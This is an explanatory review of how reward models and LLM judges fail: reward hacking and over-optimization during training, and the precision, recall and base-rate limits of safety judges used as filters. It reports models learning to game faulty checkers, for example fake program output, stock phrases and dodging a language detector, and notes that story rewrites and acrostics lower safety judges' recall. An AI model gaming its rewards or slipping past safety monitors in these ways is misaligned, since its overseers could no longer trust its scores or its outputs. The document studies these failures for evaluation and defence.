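Reward models learn tendencies like this from their training data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that people tend to prefer long responses and that reward models can learn this preference. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

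### What decides whether the model exploits an error

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimals, adding specific errors to a reliable answer checker. Random errors at moderate rates delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word, the damage was much greater and depended on the word.

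When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still got most of the arithmetic right, but stopped improving early. When the word was "python", the model learned to write what looked like a computer program followed by a made-up result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracy of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% without errors.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with conditional advantage, the average advantage that responses with the feature would have if every reward were correct. It is positive if those responses tend to be better than the others in their group. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage made training collapse, while common phrases with a positive one made it level off too soon. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually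 died out, because the correct rewards discouraged them before the model could exploit them.

The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how well training went. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the right one, and accuracy levelled off. When it accepted these wrong answers only if they fell on one side of the right one, the initial error rate was lower but training went worse, apparently because this pushed the model to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

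In another test, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to add repetitive English words that caused the language detector to make errors. Both then learned the arithmetic, though later than usual. Training can lead a model to change how it answers when correct answers are rejected, but it doesn't discourage wrong answers that are rewarded.

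Models don't exploit every consistent error. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programming tests that accepted some faulty programs. The errors inflated the training reward by about 8 points but hardly affected accuracy on other problems. They did not become more common over 800 training steps. In another study, researchers deliberately gave judges eight biases. Models learned to exploit six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but not the other two.

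### Over-optimization with real judges

Researchers call it over-optimization when a model's score from the judge keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

Random noise averages out, but training can raise the score by increasing either of the other two terms, and it favours whichever is easier to increase.

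The best-known early study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). It used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, because collecting human ratings throughout training would have been too expensive. Smaller "proxy" reward models were trained on the gold model's preferences and then used to train other models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that true quality typically improves for a while during such training and then often falls, even as the proxy's score keeps rising. Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

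Plesner and colleagues recently found the same pattern with language-model judges when they replaced their programming tests with a judge that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's true score peaked at 0.871 and ended at 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's own scores rose. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the programs that passed the tests, but the smaller one also accepted more failing programs. They did only one training run with each judge.

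Some judges have weaknesses that don't depend on content. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhao and colleagues trained a model with a judge that tended to accept anything beginning with a stock phrase about reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". When Li, Wu and Liu trained models on mathematics with a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

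A judge can also apply its instructions correctly and still train a model to give worse answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a strong judge trained a model to answer medical questions by checking each answer against a list of criteria. Three leading models then compared its answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. The trained model had learned to satisfy the criteria at the expense of qualities they left out, such as relevance and conciseness. Improving the judge's agreement with people on each criterion would not have fixed this.

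Using several judges doesn't reliably remove judge error, because judges make many of the same errors. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that a tendency in the judge can become a fixed rule in the model it trains. If judges are doubtful about certain answers, the model can learn to refuse to give them, and a jury still transfers the doubts its members share.

Egashira and colleagues found that using a reliable checker on every tenth step was enough to prevent an early plateau, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python". The model usually kept the feature that fooled the faulty checker, but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

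### Why the most accurate reward model may not be the best teacher

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy on response pairs and the quality of the model it trained. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce models of quite different quality.

One reason, according to Razin and colleagues, is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose one reward model gives three responses scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another gives them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Both reward models have the same accuracy, but the second model's scores are so close together that they change the model being trained very little. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores as reward variance, which is the variance across responses that the model being trained is likely to write. They prove that the minimum training time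 needed for a given improvement grows as this variance shrinks, doubling when the variance falls to an eighth of its original value.

To test this, they trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs from the language model they planned to train and from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the scores of the reward model that defined true quality, without changing their order.

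| Pairs written by the model to be trained | Reward variance | Accuracy on that model's responses | Accuracy on the existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Squeezed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with squeezed scores improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones. Across the six reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement after one pass through the training data. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.28 when measured on responses from the model being trained and −0.51 when measured on the existing dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

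The negative correlations depend on the artificial sixth reward model and don't mean accuracy is harmful. Among the other five, variance and accuracy on the model's own responses rose together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. High variance is also a drawback when the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own scores, but not the largest increase in true quality. These experiments measured true quality by the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM, not by human ratings.

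The main experiments also used a training method that, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Dividing by it would cancel any uniform shrinking of the differences within a group, so reward variance may matter less in GRPO. It would not restore differences lost when the judge gave tied scores.

The best reward model can depend on which language model it trains. Razin and colleagues used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65 to 91, to train several language models, and no reward model was best for all of them. A benchmark that gives each reward model one score can't predict which will work best for each language model.

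### Measuring accuracy on the model's own responses

Instance-level accuracy is a much better test of a judge used for training than system-level agreement, but only if the test instances resemble those in training. They should be responses to the same prompt, written by the model that the judge will train. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on the existing dataset would have favoured the reward model that was worst at judging responses from the model being trained. Reward models like this trained the model poorly and tended to cause over-optimization.

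Very low accuracy is still a useful warning. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Yan and colleagues, judges with 81% accuracy or less made models worse than before training, while judges with 92% or more improved them. If the errors of an 81% judge were random and balanced, J would be about 0.6 and the model should have improved, so the errors were probably not random. Above some level, extra accuracy may add little. A checker that was far more accurate than a standard one on a fixed test raised the trained model's results by only 0.8 points.

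A judge's accuracy can also change as the model being trained changes. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger. That study did not involve training, but training is meant to make a model stronger. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of error on the model's own responses at the start and end of training. They also caution that most of this research covers mathematics, and that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

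Detecting a large change in the judge's agreement with humans takes few labels. With 100 human labels before training and 100 more partway through, the estimated change has a standard error of about five points, so a fall from 95% to 75% would be obvious. Reading the responses that the judge wrongly accepted may reveal the feature they share before it becomes common.

A second AI judge can replace some of the human labels. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from a different model family score the model's responses every 20 steps. A widening gap between the two judges' scores suggests that the model is learning to get higher scores from the first judge without a matching improvement in quality. A constant gap doesn't matter, even if the stronger judge is always five points harsher. But the gap may not widen if both judges have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe models whose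 outputs got undeservedly high scores from both the judge used in training and the one meant to check it, so some of the checks still need human labels.

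## What changes when a judge must flag individual cases?

Leaderboards and training both combine many verdicts, so random errors can offset each other. In other uses, each verdict has its own consequence. A company might use a judge to block a chatbot's reply before anyone reads it, to send a conversation to a human reviewer, or to mark an AI agent's transcript as unsafe. If the judge passes one dangerous reply and blocks one harmless one, the number of blocked replies is right, but one user has read dangerous advice and another has lost a useful answer.

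Accuracy reveals little about these errors because the base rate, the share of all outputs that are harmful, is usually low. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags. The false negative rate is 1 − recall, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the judge flags. According to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety judges, false positives block safe content and make a product less useful, while false negatives expose users to unsafe content.

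### 99% accuracy with half the harmful outputs missed

Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 10,000 outputs are harmful. A judge flags 100 outputs, but only 50 of them are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Passed | 50 | 9,850 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Suppose a judge screens 10,000 outputs, 100 of which are harmful. It misses 50 harmful outputs and wrongly flags 50 harmless ones. These errors cancel out, so its estimate of the rate of harmful outputs, 1%, is exactly right. But its precision and recall are both 50%, so half its flags are wrong and half the harmful outputs reach users. Its accuracy is 99%, the same as that of a judge that never flags anything.

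Cohen's κ reflects the judge's weakness better than the 99% raw agreement does. Chance alone would produce agreement on 98.02% of outputs, so κ is (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.49. But κ doesn't show whether the errors are mostly misses or false alarms.

The same judge can still correctly rank two systems by safety. Suppose 1% of system A's outputs and 2% of system B's are harmful. For both systems, the judge catches half the harmful outputs and flags about 0.5% of the harmless ones, so it flags about 1.0% of A's outputs and 1.5% of B's. With 10,000 outputs from each system, it would rank A as safer more than 99% of the time, but it would miss about 50 harmful outputs from A and 100 from B.

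Conversely, a model that does slightly worse on one kind of task may never produce an output that a judge would flag, even though the gap shows in its average results across many matched tasks.

### Choosing how much to flag

Many judges give a score or probability, and the company chooses the threshold above which to flag an output. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful outputs but also causes more false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold makes the judge in the example flag 1,000 outputs, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones.

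| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs flagged | 50 | 90 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 50 | 910 |
| Precision | 50% | 9% |
| Recall | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 99% | 90.8% |
| κ | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Estimated rate of harm (true rate 1%) | 1% | 10% |

The lower threshold looks much worse on accuracy, κ and the estimated rate, but it may be the better choice. If a person reviews every flagged output, the lower threshold catches 40 more harmful outputs but requires 900 more reviews, or about 23 for each additional harmful output caught. The extra reviews are worthwhile if a missed case could lead to a serious injury, but not if the worst outcome is a rude reply. If the judge blocks outputs automatically, the lower threshold also blocks 860 more harmless answers.

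### Why precision on a test set doesn't carry over

Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the judge. If *b* is the base rate,

precision = recall × *b* / (recall × *b* + false positive rate × (1 − *b*)).

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety judges on 100 responses, half of them harmful. The most accurate judge, WildGuard, caught 49 of the 50 harmful responses and wrongly flagged six of the 50 harmless ones, for a precision of 89%. With the same error rates on 10,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful, it would catch 98 of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 1,188 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 8%. Most everyday outputs have nothing to do with harm, so the judge would probably raise fewer false alarms, but a balanced test set can't show how many.

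The base rate can also vary widely within one product. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 538 risky queries in Chinese and 8,877 altered versions designed to get around safety training. Across the four models, 0.93% to 3.35% of responses to the original queries were unsafe, compared with 11.68% to 30.05% of responses to the altered ones. The table shows what these base rates would mean for a judge with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

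| Queries | Unsafe responses | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original, safest model | 0.93% | 14% |
| Original, least safe model | 3.35% | 38% |
| Altered, safest model | 11.68% | 70% |
| Altered, least safe model | 30.05% | 89% |

A company that measured this judge's precision on deliberate attacks might expect about one flag in ten to be a false alarm, but on the original queries to the safest model, six in seven flags would be false alarms.

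### Changes of style and policy

Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on the base rate, but they can change with the kind of output. To test this, Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 100 responses as bullet points, as news reports and as stories. New human labels matched the original ones on at least 99% of the rewritten responses, so the rewriting hardly changed which responses were harmful. The table compares the original responses with the stories. Half the responses in each set were harmful, so an ideal judge would flag 50%.

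| Judge | False negative rate, original | False negative rate, stories | Share flagged, original | Share flagged, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.12 | 0.36 | 55% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.70 | 30% | 17% |
| WildGuard | 0.02 | 0.12 | 55% | 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 54% | 58% |

The HarmBench judge missed 18 of the 50 harmful responses when they read like stories, compared with six before. With only 50 harmful responses, the smaller changes could be due to chance. An error like this can also distort a safety ranking, because three of the four judges would make a system that tends to write stories look safer than it is. Bullet points, however, made all four judges slightly more accurate.

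Newer tests have found similar weaknesses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit against 6,642 human labels, found that judges often did little better than chance when the attack, the model or the type of harm changed. Its labels covered only outputs that another judge had flagged, which left out the easy refusals. Yang and colleagues tested seven judges on the altered Chinese queries, and none had both the highest recall and the lowest false positive rate. Two alterations used acrostics, which hide a message in, for example, the first character of each line. Both lowered the recall of all seven judges. A group of AI models produced the reference labels, and three human experts checked samples.

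Two judges that usually agree can still disagree about most of the responses that at least one of them flags. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard and a judge based on DeepSeek labelled the same 400 responses from a model trained for safety. They agreed on 361, or 90.25%. But the DeepSeek judge passed 26 of the 62 responses that Llama Guard marked as unsafe. Of the 75 responses that at least one judge flagged, both flagged only 36. Without human labels, the comparison can't show which judge was right.

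A company's policy may also differ from the standard a judge learned in training. A news organisation may need detailed descriptions of violence that a general chatbot should avoid. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges would follow a changed definition of safety, and found that they mostly kept to their own. The judges were better at using new facts. When a prompt contained slang or referred to events after July 2024, a short explanation raised their average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.06. Because a judge may not follow an unusual policy even when instructed to, a company that has one needs to test the judge on examples that people have labelled under that policy.

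### Choosing a judge by the decisions it will make

A general agreement score can favour the wrong judge for a filter. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, compared the judges that such scores select with those whose allow-or-suppress decisions match people's. The two can differ because raters often find more than one answer reasonable. A comment may be toxic on one reading and harmless on another, but most rating forms make people pick one answer.

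Suppose 20% of raters label a comment "toxic" when they can choose only one answer, and 30% of the others think "toxic" would also be reasonable. Then 20% + 0.3 × 80% = 44% of raters would accept the label. A cautious platform might want to suppress anything that at least 40% of raters would accept as toxic, which includes this comment. But only 20% of the recorded ratings are "toxic", so a judge that allows the comment will seem to agree with the raters.

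Guerdan and colleagues studied 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed most with the single-answer ratings, and Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight. But Mistral Small's filtering decisions were the closest to the human decisions, and Claude's were 30% less consistent with the human decisions. In the final version, which tested nine models, they report that the usual way of choosing a judge led to performance up to 31% worse than their own method.

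These losses partly depend on assumptions about the raters. The datasets didn't record which other answers people would have accepted, so Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of possibilities. Single-answer agreement became a worse guide as they assumed that a larger share of raters would also have accepted the other answer.

The same problem can affect estimates of a system's average quality. On a task on summary fluency, the judge that scored best on one agreement measure misestimated the share of fluent outputs by 28 percentage points more than the best available judge did.

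Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions on when to use it, or letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. A developer who already has single-answer ratings can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample. In their experiments, 100 items with both kinds were enough to choose a judge almost as well as with complete data.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge or a person

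A judge doesn't have to decide every case. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method that keeps a judge's verdict only when the judge is confident enough, and otherwise passes the case to a stronger judge. For a single judge, the method works as follows:

1. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence level for several hundred cases that people have already judged.
2. Starting with a very high confidence threshold, the developer counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it, and calculates an upper bound on the true disagreement rate.
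3. The developer lowers the threshold in steps for as long as this bound stays within the permitted rate.
4. On new cases, the judge decides those above the final threshold and passes on the rest.

For example, if the judge disagrees with people on 36 of the 300 cases above a threshold, the observed disagreement rate is 12% and the upper bound on the true rate is just under 15%. A developer who wants at least 85% agreement can therefore accept this threshold. Each stronger judge gets its own threshold, and cases that no judge can decide confidently can go to a person.

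The method works best when the judge's confidence predicts agreement with people. GPT-4 assigned its verdicts probabilities that were too high, with an average calibration error of about 22 percentage points on one dataset. Jung and colleagues reduced the error to about 10 points by showing the model examples of several annotators' choices, having it predict each annotator's verdict, and averaging the predictions.

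In a test on Arena comparisons, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78% of the time. With a target of 85% agreement, a sequence of three judges decided 63.2% of the comparisons and left the others undecided. The sequence met the target in 91% of 1,000 runs, in line with the method's 90% guarantee, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the decisions. The guarantee also held when the calibration cases and the new cases came from different systems. In a related test, people disagreed with each other more about the comparisons that the judges left undecided, so the method seems to leave undecided the cases that really are harder.

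However, this guarantee doesn't ensure that a company will find rare harmful outputs, because it limits disagreements as a share of all the cases the judges decide, not of the harmful ones. If 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, a judge that confidently passed every output would agree with people 99% of the time and meet a 95% target while missing all 100 harmful ones. To guarantee recall, the company would need a calibration set of harmful outputs and a limit on how many of them the judge could confidently pass.

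### When a judge is confidently wrong

Escalation corrects an error only if the first judge is unsure and the next one is right. Suppose the judge in the 10,000-output example is unsure about 20 of the 50 harmful outputs it misses. A stronger judge that catches half of those 20 would raise recall from 50% to 60%. A perfect human reviewer would raise it only to 70%, because the first judge would never escalate the other 30.

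Judges also share many of their errors, and Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that this can be true even of judges with very different designs. They compared two decision models, Jev from TypeSafe and Decider from Perplexity, with three inexpensive language models on human-rated material such as essays and chatbot replies. A decision model gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, whereas a language model can reason before it answers.

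A further test used the decision models' most confident errors, 12 from each of seven datasets. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. They repeated Decider's wrong answer in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9%.

On six of the seven datasets, both decision models tended to be less confident when they were wrong, as escalation requires. But passing their uncertain cases to a language model never raised accuracy by more than 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when Rao and Callison-Burch used the correct answers to choose the threshold. For Decider, this was largely because it was already the best judge on most datasets. More expensive language models did not solve the problem. The main benefit of escalation was lower cost, since on most datasets it could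 match the best language model for less than half the price.

Some of these confident errors may be defensible answers. On datasets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed. The study covered response quality more than safety, so the rates may differ for harmful outputs. Still, the acrostics that lowered the recall of all seven safety judges suggest that those judges share weaknesses too.

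People have to check some of the outputs that the judge passed with high confidence to find its confident errors. This takes a lot of reading when harm is rare. In the 10,000-output example, a random sample of 1,000 passed outputs would contain only about five harmful ones. If reviewers found exactly five, and already knew that the judge had caught 50 harmful outputs, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 30% to 76%.

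Reviewers can find more harmful outputs by sampling heavily from those that another model rates as risky, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a tool from Meta that combines model scores with random sampling to estimate how common such content is. The paper also recommends continuing to check AI labels against human judgment, because models, content and policies change. The sample should still include some outputs rated as low risk, since the model that rates them may miss the same cases as the judge.
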